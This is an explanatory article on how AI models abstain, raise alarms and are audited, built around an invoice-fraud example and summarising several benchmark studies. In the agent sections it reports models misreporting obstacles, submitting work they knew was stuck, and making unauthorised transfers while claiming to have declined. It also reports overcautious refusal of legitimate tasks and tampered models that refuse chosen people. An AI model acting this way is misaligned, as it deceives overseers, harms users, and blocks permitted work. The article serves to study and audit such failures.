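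If paying a fraudulent invoice costs $2,000 and blocking an honest one costs $100, the company needs a separate penalty for each mistake. On the same scale, the penalty is 99 for a wrong approval and 4 for a wrong block, which again gives Chow's cut-offs of 1% and 80%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* proposes stating the threshold $t$ in each question and setting the penalty for a wrong answer at $t/(1-t)$, so a threshold of 90% means a penalty of 9. One model could then serve users for whom errors do different amounts of harm. A fraud model could receive the threshold as an extra input field, but it would need training on many thresholds to learn how to use the field.

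### Building the decision into the model

One approach trains the model to decide for itself when to answer. SelectiveNet, which Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv introduced in 2019, is a neural network with one output for the answer and another for whether to give it. Training adjusts both together to minimise

$$\text{selective risk} + \lambda\,\max(0,\; c - \text{coverage})^2.$$

Here $c$ is the coverage that the developer wants, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for falling short of it. Without the penalty, the network could reach a very low error rate by answering only a few easy cases. With $c = 90\%$ and $\lambda = 32$, a network that answers 80% of cases gets a penalty of 0.32, which is probably more than it could gain by being so selective. A third output has to answer every training example, so the network keeps learning from the cases it would reject.

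Developers can also add unusual examples to the training data and label them "no answer". The experiments with keyboards and porcupines showed that this mainly helps with inputs that resemble the added examples.

A simple method for language models is to fine-tune them to say "I don't know". In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared their own method with a version of R-Tuning. For the R-Tuning version, they sampled 256 answers to each training question, and if all were wrong, they replaced the correct answer in the training data with "I don't know".

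TruthRL uses reinforcement learning with rewards of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. The model attempts each training question several times, and the training algorithm compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. Suppose that out of five attempts, one is right, one is an abstention and three are wrong. The average reward is −0.4, so the abstention is above average and becomes more likely. If three are right, one is an abstention and one is wrong, the average is +0.4 and abstention becomes less likely. Abstention becomes more likely only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which matches the 50% threshold for $L = 1$. A reward of −1 for anything but a right answer could not have this effect, because it treats abstentions and errors alike.

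The table shows average results on four sets of factual questions for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight language model that had to answer from memory:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Errors among answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% | 73% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% | 79% |
| Reinforcement learning, right-or-wrong reward | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% | 71% |
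| "I don't know" fine-tuning | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% | 54% |
| TruthRL | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% | 41% |

Both kinds of training that did not account for abstention nearly eliminated it. The "I don't know" fine-tuning made the model abstain too often and cut right answers by more than half. TruthRL made almost as few errors as that fine-tuning and gave nearly twice as many right answers.

Even so, 41% of TruthRL's answers were wrong. That error rate is acceptable when a wrong answer does no more harm than a right answer does good, but it would be far too high for invoices. The questions were hard for a small model without reference material. When Wei and colleagues gave a similar model, Llama 3.1 8B, documents to consult, TruthRL cut its errors from 54.1% to 18.8% of all questions and raised its right answers from 37.7% to 44.4%.

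Another option is to reward a model for stating its confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) trained a language model to give a numerical confidence with each answer. The reward combined correctness with a penalty, the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong). If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.24 for a model that states 60% and 0.40 for one that states 100%, so the model earns more reward by stating 60%. Training improved both accuracy and calibration. The developer can choose the confidence threshold for abstaining after training.

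### Leaving the decision outside the model

The other approach lets the model answer every question, then withholds answers whose confidence is below a threshold. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares the two approaches when both answer the same share of questions (equal coverage). Comparing raw scores would be misleading, because a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy makes far fewer errors than one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy, but the second might do just as well if it gave only its most confident 5% of answers.

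They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on three sets of factual questions: Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA. To find out why trained abstention sometimes does better, they split the selective risk at coverage $c$ into parts:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} - G_{\text{ans}} - \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}}.$$

The starting model's error rate is $r_0$. Answering ability, $G_{\text{ans}}$, is the number of wrong answers that training corrected minus the number of right answers it made wrong, all divided by the number of questions answered. Distinguishing ability, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of abstentions that were on questions the starting model got wrong.

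Suppose the starting model gets 40 of 100 questions wrong. After training, it abstains on 50, of which it would originally have got 30 wrong. Among the 50 that it still answers, it corrects six old errors and makes two new ones. That leaves 40 − 30 − 6 + 2 = 6 errors, a selective risk of 12%. The formula gives the same result, with $G_{\text{ans}} = 4/50$ and $G_{\text{dis}} = 30/50$:

$$\frac{0.4}{0.5} - 0.08 - 1 \times 0.6 = 0.12.$$

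TruthRL's distinguishing ability averaged 84.3%. A threshold on the probability the model gave to the words of its answer scored only 59.5%, but a threshold on semantic entropy, a better confidence estimate, scored 84.6%. To compute semantic entropy, the software samples ten more answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups. The entropy is 0 if all ten agree and 0.50 if they split eight to two. With a good enough confidence estimate, a threshold worked as well as TruthRL for deciding when to abstain, and the rest of TruthRL's advantage came from better answers.

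That suggested training a model for accuracy alone and adding the threshold afterwards, which Zhang and colleagues call TAPS. Their most reliable confidence estimate came from a probe, a small statistical model that uses the language model's internal representation to predict whether an answer is right. The table gives average selective risk with the probe. UCPO, a newer reinforcement-learning method, adjusts the credit for abstaining during training. Each row has its own coverage, so only figures in the same row are comparable.

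| Trained method | Trained abstention | Starting model with threshold | Accuracy training, then threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 28.98% | 24.77% | 20.86% |
| TruthRL, three reward settings | 27.45% | 31.37% | 25.96% |
| UCPO | 31.96% | 26.14% | 22.55% |

Training a model for accuracy and then setting a threshold for abstaining led to a lower selective risk (the error rate on the questions a model answers) than each method that trained the model to abstain. The average difference ranged from 1.5 to 9.4 percentage points. The smallest, against TruthRL, is not very reliable because it came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, on which selective risk was 5.05 points lower. TruthRL did slightly better on average on the other two models. The reported error rates probably overstate the errors of every method, because the automated grader rejected some correct answers that human graders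 accepted.

The stronger argument for the external threshold is that a company can adjust it. Zhang and colleagues trained TruthRL with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, keeping +1 for right answers and −1 for errors. In theory, these rewards make answering worthwhile when the model's chance of being right is above 25%, 50% and 75% respectively, so coverage, the share of questions it answers, should fall as the abstention reward rises. But coverage for Qwen2.5-7B on TriviaQA stayed at 73% or 74%, and in eight of the nine combinations of model and question set it varied by less than five points. In the ninth, it rose from 38% to 46% as the abstention reward increased.

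A company that sets $L = 24$ therefore can't assume that its model will answer only when its confidence is at least 96%. The penalty gives the correct incentive, but training may not produce the behaviour it rewards most. If the cost of an abstention later rises from $20 to $50, the threshold should fall from 96% to 90%. The company can change an external threshold by editing one number, but if the decision is trained into the model, it has to retrain the model and may still not get the coverage it wants.

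Adding an external threshold to a model that already abstains can only withhold more answers, because the threshold can't release an answer the model never produced. But at low coverage, TruthRL with such a threshold sometimes did better than TAPS, so the two approaches can complement each other.

The external approach depends on the quality of the confidence estimate, which accuracy training can reduce. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, this training raised accuracy by 2.4 to 5.9 points but often weakened the model's own uncertainty signals, particularly for Llama. The probe was less affected because the researchers refitted it after training. A company that updates its model should also refit its probe, or at least check that the old threshold still works.

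Asking a model to check its own answer is a less dependable way to estimate whether the answer is right. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026) tested this on five small models. On science questions, self-checking raised Qwen2.5-7B's AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones from 0.555 to 0.886. On questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, it lowered TinyLlama's AUROC from 0.562 to 0.363, which means the model tended to express more confidence in its wrong answers than in its right ones. Summing word probabilities, which needs no second question, often worked better.

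### What carries over to a fraud model?

The reward rule and the split into answering and distinguishing ability are arithmetic, so they apply to any model that can abstain. Zhang and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Feng and colleagues that found a similar pattern in classifiers, where the gains from a learned reject option can come from a stronger classifier instead of better rejection. For a fraud model, this favours improving the model first and adding a threshold afterwards.

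The best confidence estimates don't transfer so easily. Semantic entropy needs a model that can give different answers to the same input, but most fraud models return the same score every time. A company could train several models and measure their disagreement, although that has the weaknesses described earlier. A probe needs examples of the model's mistakes. The silent model in the invoice example makes 98 mistakes a day, but in 94 of them it blocks an honest invoice, so a probe trained on all 98 would mostly learn about the cheaper kind of error. In the other four, it pays a fraudulent invoice. These add up to about 1,460 a year, and the company can use only the ones it discovers.

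Zhang and colleagues tested only models with seven or eight billion parameters, and only on short factual questions. They didn't test tasks in which a model takes a series of actions, or events as rare as invoice fraud. They also left out questions on which any of the methods produced an unusable output, but a pipeline has to send those cases somewhere too.

Training a network to decide when to abstain may be more useful when the network is small. A network that doesn't have to answer the hardest tenth of cases can use its limited capacity on the others, which is part of the appeal of SelectiveNet. A company can test this by comparing SelectiveNet with an ordinary network of the same size that abstains below a confidence threshold, with both set to answer the same share of cases.

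### Agents that guess instead of asking

An agent, which carries out a task in many steps, can also respond to doubt by asking someone. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HIL-BENCH*, tested whether agents ask when they should. They planted three to five obstacles, such as a missing value, an ambiguous request or two contradictory instructions, in each of 300 software and database tasks. Agents could ask a simulated colleague questions, but the colleague gave the missing information only if a question targeted one of the obstacles.

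The table shows how often each model succeeded in at least one of three attempts, first with all the missing information supplied and then when it had to ask:

| Model | Database: supplied | Database: had to ask | Software: supplied | Software: had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
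| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

These drops exaggerate how rarely the agents asked good questions, because an agent had to resolve every obstacle to pass. An agent with an 80% chance of resolving each of four obstacles would resolve all four only 41% of the time. But the agents resolved well under 80% of the obstacles. On database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% and GPT-5.3-Codex only 14%. On software tasks, no model resolved more than 37%.

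When the GPT models failed, they usually hadn't detected that anything was missing. Claude sometimes had, but carried on. In 45% of the failures that Trinh and colleagues classed as alignment failures, Claude identified in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a model with 32 billion parameters to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 for each question that targeted an obstacle, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward based on the share of obstacles it found. Leaving the final reward aside, asking a question raises the expected reward if the question has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. After training on 120 tasks, the model asked more relevant questions, found more obstacles and completed more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa,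 so it probably learned something more general than where obstacles occur in databases.

Newer models may be better at this. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra, which Trinh and colleagues didn't test, asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome and waits for a reply before consequential decisions.

Agents seldom ask, perhaps partly because they expect to succeed. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had agents attempt 100 difficult programming tasks. A second agent based on the same model then reviewed each solution and estimated the chance that it was correct. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the average estimate was 73%, but only 35% of the solutions worked. The corresponding figures were 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro, and 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5.

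The estimates also ranked the solutions poorly, with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.58, so setting a threshold on them would help little. Across all the methods that Kaddour and colleagues tried, 62% of the estimates for failed solutions were 70% or higher.

Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs made its estimates more realistic. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates almost equally for good and bad solutions, so the ranking didn't improve. The other two models lowered theirs more for bad solutions, though with only 100 tasks that difference could be due to chance.

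### Obstacles that agents don't report

An agent may also detect an obstacle and fail to mention it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that in two tests the new models failed to mention obstacles that blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a separate page on "Blocker Deception".

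*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the system card's overview calls these "known obstacles". If the models knew about the obstacles, the problem was their failure to report them, and better detection would not have helped. OpenAI substantially reduced the omissions by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent. This remedy is simple and suggests that the models can report obstacles when told to. But it protects only users of software that includes the instructions, and the experiment with written policies on pausing showed that models can interpret the same text very differently.

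For an invoice company, the danger is that an agent can't open the file of supplier accounts but still reports that it has checked them. The payment program would then send the money without verifying the report. A tripwire would catch this by checking the system's log to confirm that the agent read the file.

### Can developers train alarms in the same way?

The reward rule also works for alarms if the values are changed. Suppose investigating an invoice costs $20 and catching a fraud saves $2,000. A true alarm then gains $1,980 and a false one loses $20, so the rewards can be set to +99 and −1, with 0 for staying silent. On average, raising an alarm saves money when the probability of fraud exceeds 1%.

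The low base rate of fraud makes this training difficult. If ten of 100,000 invoices are fraudulent, only about one in 80 batches of 128 training examples contains a fraud. A model that starts by raising alarms at random loses about 0.99 reward per alarm on average, so reinforcement learning may train it to stop raising alarms before it has seen enough frauds to learn to recognize them.

Developers can work around this by adding more frauds to the training data, provided they correct the scores afterwards. If half the training invoices are fraudulent, the odds of fraud are 9,999 times as high as in real life. A score of 99% then means odds of 99 to 1 in the training data, but only about 1 to 101 among real invoices, or roughly a 1% chance of fraud. The company should therefore set the alarm at a score of 99%. If it used 50%, it would flag invoices with as little as a 1 in 10,000 chance of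 being fraudulent, the same as the average invoice.

When real examples are too few, developers can make artificial ones, for instance by changing the bank account on genuine invoices. The closest evidence that this can work comes from an experiment by Trinh and colleagues, in which people planted all the obstacles. But every task contained at least three obstacles, so an agent was always right to suspect that something was missing. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the trained model would ask questions when nothing was wrong, and such false alarms are the main problem for an alarm on rare events.

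Artificial examples can also teach a shortcut. If the tool that creates the forgeries always writes dates in the same format, the model may learn to detect that format, much as the chest X-ray models learned to look for the tube. Developers can check for this by leaving one type of fraud out of training and testing whether the alarm still detects it. They should also run some honest invoices through the same tool without making them fraudulent, so that its traces appear in both groups.

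A deployed alarm's results are a biased source of new training data. Staff investigate the invoices that trigger it, so the company learns about false alarms quickly and about missed frauds late or never. A model retrained on these results would be penalised for almost every false alarm but for few of its misses, so it would raise fewer alarms over time. The labels can also be wrong. If a manager who is paying a bribe dismisses the alarms about it, retraining teaches the model to ignore similar payments. An auditor can correct some of these labels by investigating a random sample of dismissed alarms, and is much more likely to find fraud in that sample than among invoices that never triggered an alarm.

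## Auditing abstention and alarms

Careful training doesn't guarantee that a model will abstain at the right times once a company starts using it. An auditor of the invoice model must therefore check that it abstains when it should, that it answers when it should, that it treats groups of suppliers alike, and that its alarms reach somebody who acts on them.

The easiest figure to obtain is the abstention rate, which is 0.15% for the abstaining version in the invoice example. A program that left 150 random invoices unanswered each day would have the same rate, but its 150 would include a fraud only about once every 67 days, while the model's include five a day. The rate limits how many abstentions can be needless, but it doesn't show whether any were justified. It can also stay the same while the model stops abstaining on forgeries and starts abstaining on one honest supplier's invoices.

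Comparing the rates for different groups isn't enough either, because the model's answers may be less accurate for some groups than for others. A count of alarms also doesn't show whether anyone read them. Knight Capital's software sent 97 emails about an error before the market opened, but staff generally didn't review them when they arrived.

### What a clean sample shows

Suppose the auditor picks 3,000 approved invoices at random, investigates each one thoroughly and finds no fraud. If a share $p$ of all approved invoices is fraudulent, the chance of such a clean sample is $(1-p)^{3000}$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ that makes this chance 5%:

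$$(1-p)^{3000} = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{3000} = 0.1\%.$$

The company approves about 99,900 invoices a day, so the bound allows for about 100 missed frauds a day. But only ten frauds arrive each day, so the bound doesn't rule out the model missing all of them. Even a program that approved every invoice would produce a clean sample of 3,000 about 74% of the time.

A bigger sample helps, but to show that the model misses at most four frauds a day, the auditor would need about 75,000 invoices, all of them clean. Checking them at 200 a day would take more than a year. Even if the model missed only one fraud a day, a sample of that size would contain at least one missed fraud more than half the time.

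The auditor can learn more by checking cases where fraud is common. Checking every invoice the model abstained on in a month would involve 4,500 cases and find about 150 frauds, enough to divide the cases into groups and compare their fraud rates. With the unequal costs used earlier, the model should abstain only when the probability of fraud is between 1% and 80%. The average among its abstentions is 3.3%, which is within that range, but some groups could still fall outside it. For example, two-thirds of the cases might have a fraud rate of 0.2% and the rest a rate of 9.6%. The model should then have approved the first group, and a month of checks would probably reveal this.

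Abstaining on an honest invoice isn't necessarily a mistake. Holding the possible duplicate for €480 may have been reasonable even if it turns out to be a bill for a second delivery. The auditor should judge the abstention by the information available to the model at the time.

Checking abstentions or high-scoring invoices can't reveal frauds that the model confidently approves, such as the bribe. To find those, the auditor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the model, such as complaints from suppliers or a comparison of suppliers' bank accounts with employees'.

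### Planting frauds

Auditors can create test cases instead of waiting for real frauds. Suppose an auditor adds 200 forged invoices to the stream over several weeks, and the model catches 180 of them. Its detection rate on these forgeries is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 85% to 93%. Because all 200 invoices are fraudulent, they provide far more information about detection than 3,000 random invoices would.

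The result applies only to frauds like those planted. If the model catches 90% of forgeries, but 30% of real frauds are bribes that it never catches and the rest are forgeries, its true detection rate is 63%. The auditor should therefore plant several types of fraud and report each one separately, although this makes each estimate less precise. If the model catches 45 of 50 cases of one type, the 95% confidence interval is about 79% to 96%.

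Airports have used planted tests for many years. In threat image projection, an X-ray machine adds a picture of a weapon or bomb to the image of a passenger's real bag. The machine then reveals that the picture was a test, whether the screener reported it or missed it. Supervisors can then estimate each screener's detection rate, even though most screeners will never see a real bomb.

The planted pictures may also keep screeners alert. In a 2005 laboratory study by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The staff who check fraud alarms face a similar problem, since fewer than one in a hundred of their alarms is correct. Planted frauds would make correct alarms less rare.

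The invoice auditor should test the whole chain, from the model to the person who blocks the payment. Suppose the model raises an alarm for 90% of planted frauds, and 98% of those alarms reach the fraud team. The team opens 80% of the alarms it receives before the payment is due, and correctly blocks 90% of the frauds it examines. The chain then stops

$$0.90 \times 0.98 \times 0.80 \times 0.90 \approx 63.5\%$$

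of the planted frauds. An audit of the model alone would have reported 90%. If the system records the time of each step, the auditor can also identify the weakest one, which here is opening the alarms in time.

A test of this kind can include messages that cancel an alarm. At Kenwood High School, the principal received the gun alert but overlooked its cancellation. A rehearsal might have exposed that fault before armed police confronted a student. The rehearsal would have to stop before anyone called the police.

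The auditor must also ensure that the company never pays a planted invoice. A separate program can hold a confidential list of the planted invoices and cancel any payment for them at the last step. The people who run the model shouldn't see the list, because they could tune the model to it or warn the fraud team. The auditor should also plant some strange but legitimate invoices, such as one for a ship, to test whether the model abstains too often.

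### Why tests have to recur

A successful test shows only that a safeguard worked when it was tested. Chemical plants have the same problem with emergency valves, which may sit unused for months. If a valve jams, nobody will know until the next test or emergency. Engineers call a test for such hidden faults a proof test.

Suppose hidden faults occur at a constant rate $\lambda$, and someone tests the safeguard and repairs any fault at regular intervals of length $T$. If $\lambda T$ is small, the chance that the safeguard has failed by time $t$ after a test is about $\lambda t$. Averaging this over the interval gives the probability that it will fail when needed:

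$$\text{average failure probability} \approx \frac{1}{T}\int_0^T \lambda t\,dt = \frac{\lambda T}{2}.$$

The bank-account tripwire stops three frauds a day when it works. Suppose it silently breaks once every five years on average, so $\lambda$ is 0.2 a year.

| Time between tests | Average failure probability | Frauds let through per year |
|---|---|---|
| One year | 10% | About 110 |
| One month | 0.8% | About 9 |
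| One week | 0.2% | About 2 |

The formula assumes that each test finds every fault, which is rarely true. The button on a smoke alarm, for example, may test only the siren and not the smoke sensor. If the company's test can find only 80% of possible faults, the other 20% accumulate until someone finds them another way. Over five years, these faults alone would leave the tripwire broken about 10% of the time on average, however often the company ran the test.

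Models also differ from valves in that their faults don't arrive at a constant rate. Many appear with an update or when suppliers change their invoices. The company should repeat the planted tests after every update as well as on a regular schedule. A short automated test could run every day, with a fuller audit a few times a year.

### Testing with pairs

Testing a model only on planted frauds can't show that it recognizes fraud, since a model that held every invoice would catch them all. One solution is to test the model on pairs of nearly identical cases, one that it should answer and one that it should not. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies this method to AI agents that carry out tasks with software tools.

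Their test has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs. The other task has one change, to the user's request, the data or the available tools, that makes it wrong to go ahead. For example, the request might leave out a necessary detail, or two records might contradict each other. The agent passes a pair only if it does the first task and, on the second, explicitly refuses or asks for clarification. Agents that always act or always refuse score zero, and an agent that chooses at random has an expected score of at most 25%.

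None of the 17 models Liu and colleagues tested reached 60%. The table shows the two best models, one that was strongly inclined to act, and the average of all 17:

| Model | Acted correctly | Abstained correctly | Both tasks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

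Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 have almost the same paired score, but Gemini would more often act when it shouldn't, while Claude would more often leave legitimate work undone. An auditor should therefore report the separate scores along with the paired one.

Skill at ordinary tasks was a poor guide to abstention. Within each model, completing the ordinary task in a pair had an average correlation of −0.10 with abstaining correctly on the other task. Open-weight and closed models did about equally well on ordinary tasks (81.2% and 79.6%), but closed models abstained correctly more often (62.4% versus 53.1%). Newer versions of Claude and Gemini were better at abstaining, while newer versions in the GPT-5 and DeepSeek families were better at ordinary tasks but worse at abstaining. A company therefore can't assume that a more capable model will also be better at abstaining.

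The kind of problem mattered more than when it became visible. The models' average paired score was highest, at 67%, when they lacked a necessary tool, and lowest, at 28%, when two pieces of evidence conflicted. They were no more likely to abstain correctly when a mistake would change something in the environment. They did so on 58.5% of tasks that involved an action such as sending money, compared with 61.8% of tasks that only required a report.

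Agents can also fail by acting first and declining afterwards. Seven models cancelled a flight before they pointed out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that a verification tool was missing. Three models tried to transfer $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

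To detect such cases, Liu and colleagues combined two checks. Software searched the record of the agent's actions for the ones it should have withheld, and a language model judged whether its final message was a refusal. On the tasks where the agents should have abstained, the results were:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| The agent took no forbidden action and explicitly declined. | 59.9% |
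| The agent took no forbidden action but didn't explain that it was declining. | 17.8% |
| The agent went ahead. | 19.7% |
| The agent acted and also claimed to have declined. | 2.6% |

An auditor who read only the final messages would count the last group as successes, and one who read only the record of actions would miss the second group's failure to explain itself. In problems that became visible only during the work, 74% of the failures came after a tool had given the agent the decisive information. Better detection tools would not have been enough in those cases, because the agents continued despite the evidence.

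The test has some weaknesses. Software generated all the tasks and environments, although three people who examined 100 pairs judged between 94% and 98% of them to be well designed. Each model attempted each task only once, and later models may do better. The results also don't transfer directly to a fraud model, which doesn't plan a series of actions. But paired tasks can be used to test any model that can abstain. They also give each hazardous scenario a harmless counterpart, which most of the hazardous scenarios in the experiment with enforced checks lacked.

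An auditor testing an invoice model could copy a genuine invoice and change the bank account. The model, together with its tripwires, passes if it pays the genuine invoice and holds the copy. Pairs can also test whether the model treats groups alike. If two invoices differ only in the supplier's country, and the country has no bearing on the risk, the model should treat them the same. This test won't detect every form of unequal treatment, because the model might infer the country from something the auditor left unchanged, such as the format of the address.

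Paired tests can't measure how often a model mistakenly holds honest invoices in daily use, because half the test cases are suspicious and the total is small. Even if a model paid all 263 honest invoices in such a test, the 95% upper bound on its rate of needless holds would be 1.1%, or about 1,100 invoices a day. The company's own records give a much tighter limit, since a model that holds 150 invoices a day can't hold more than 150 honest ones.

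### Checking that the doubt is genuine

The tests so far depend on the company being honest. A dishonest company could artificially lower its model's confidence about chosen people and present the resulting refusals as caution.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five datasets. The tampering changed the models' overall accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points, so an audit of accuracy would have missed it. The paper proposes checking the model's calibration, because artificial doubt makes the model right far more often than its stated confidence implies.

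The auditor needs a reference dataset, a set of cases with known answers. After running the model on them, the auditor sorts the cases into bins by the model's confidence, such as 50–60% and 60–70%. In each bin, the average confidence should roughly match the share of right answers. A common summary is the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

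where $N$ is the number of cases, $B_m$ is the set of cases in bin $m$, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence in that bin.

Suppose the reference dataset has 10,000 loan applications. In one bin of 200, the model's average confidence is 60%, but it is right about 94% of them. The gap of 0.34 is strong evidence of a problem. Yet if the other bins are perfectly calibrated, the ECE is only 0.0068, because this bin contains 2% of the cases. The audit therefore sets a limit on the gap in every bin as well as calculating an average.

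The auditor also has to be sure that the scores are real. A dishonest company could invent them or submit a different model for the audit, but an honest one may not want to reveal its model to outsiders. Rabanser and colleagues address both concerns with a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The audit has four steps:

1. The company makes a cryptographic commitment to its model, which fixes the model without disclosing it.
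2. The company runs the model on the reference cases and proves that the scores came from the committed model.
3. It proves that it has put each case into the correct bin and added up the results correctly.
4. The auditor learns whether the gap in every bin is within the limit, and nothing else about the model.

The company can't falsify the result even if it departs from the procedure. But the auditor still has to confirm that customers get the model it audited, perhaps by requesting the same kind of proof for a few real decisions.

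The table gives the results. The bin gap is the calibration error in the range of confidence that the tampering affected:

| Task | Share of cases targeted | ECE before tampering | ECE after | Bin gap after | Time per case | Data sent per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial data | 5.3% | 0.033 | 0.091 | 0.37 | 0.033 s | 0.44 MB |
| Classifying photographs | 1.0% | 0.066 | 0.182 | 0.58 | Under 333 s | Under 1.27 GB |
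| Estimating age from faces | 22.9% | 0.067 | 0.173 | 0.33 | 333 s | 1.27 GB |
| Predicting loan repayment | 2.2% | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.11 | 0.42 s | 2.79 MB |
| Predicting income | 8.4% | 0.011 | 0.023 | 0.09 | 0.73 s | 4.84 MB |

Tampering at least doubled the ECE in every test, but no single limit would work for all the models. The loan model's ECE after tampering was 0.029, less than half that of the untampered age model. The auditor therefore has to set the limit for each task, ideally using a model known to be untampered.

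The time and data an audit needs depend on the size of the model. At these speeds, an audit of the loan model with 10,000 reference cases would take about 70 minutes and send 28 gigabytes of data. The same audit of the age model would take more than five weeks and send almost 13 terabytes. These times are based on a laptop, so better hardware could reduce them, and those for the image models are estimates. An audit of a fraud model that reads a dozen fields would probably be closer to the loan model's in time and data.

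The audit works only if the reference dataset includes the people the company has targeted. When Rabanser and colleagues removed more and more of these people from the data, detection became steadily less reliable. If a company targets one of its 2,000 suppliers, and each sends the same number of invoices, a random sample of 1,000 invoices has about a 61% chance of containing none from that supplier. Even one or two such invoices would prove little. A supplier who suspects mistreatment should therefore be able to have a few hundred of its own past invoices added to the dataset.

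Who chooses the data also matters. The audit is strongest when the auditor supplies cases the company has never seen, but collecting them can be expensive. The company could supply the data more cheaply, but then the auditor has to trust it not to leave out the people it has targeted.

An honest model can fail the audit because it is badly calibrated, so Rabanser and colleagues treat a failure as a reason to investigate further. Passing doesn't show that the model abstains on the right cases, since a calibrated model can still rank its cases badly. The proof also covers only the scores, so the model could pass even if the company used a separate rule to hold a supplier's invoices. The auditor would have to find that rule in the record of what happened to each invoice.

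### What the law requires

Such records may not exist unless the law requires them. The European Union's AI Act requires them for "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, education and credit scoring, as well as safety components of regulated products. These duties don't apply yet. A July 2026 amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in the regulated products covered by Annex I. Systems already in use before those dates are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

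The amendment gives late technical standards as one reason for the delay. Only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that month. This standard covers quality management, so companies still have no official standard for measuring robustness.

The Act's *Article 12* requires that a high-risk system be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and monitor how the system operates. *Article 12 and the Logging Mandate* (2026), by the security company FireTail, explains that scheduled or manual exports don't satisfy the recording requirement, and that companies must keep the logs for at least six months. That minimum may be too short for invoices, because some frauds take longer to discover.

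The Act is also vague about what the logs should contain. It lists a few items for remote biometric identification and otherwise leaves the choice to the company's assessment of the risks, as the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* explains. A company might therefore log only the model's answers. To audit abstention, it would also need to record the model version, the score and threshold, the reason for each abstention and what the fallback did. For each alarm, it should record who received it, when they opened it and what they did.

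The Act does not require models to be able to abstain. Its *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and robustness measures "may include backup or fail-safe plans". The Act's introduction describes a fail-safe plan as letting a system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or leaves set boundaries, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 75*. A model that abstains on unfamiliar inputs would fit this description, but a company could also comply in other ways.

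Article 15 also makes companies declare their system's accuracy in its instructions. If the system can abstain, they should declare its coverage too. An eye-screening company, for example, should publish the share of photographs its system can't grade.

Providers must report serious incidents to the authorities, with deadlines set out in the European Commission's *Article 73*:

| Type of incident | Latest report after learning of it |
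|---|---|
| Most serious incidents | 15 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |

Sources differ on when this duty begins. The website artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives the later dates in 2027 and 2028. Both have a basis in the law, because the amendment postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk but not Article 73 itself. The duty to report has little practical effect until those rules apply.

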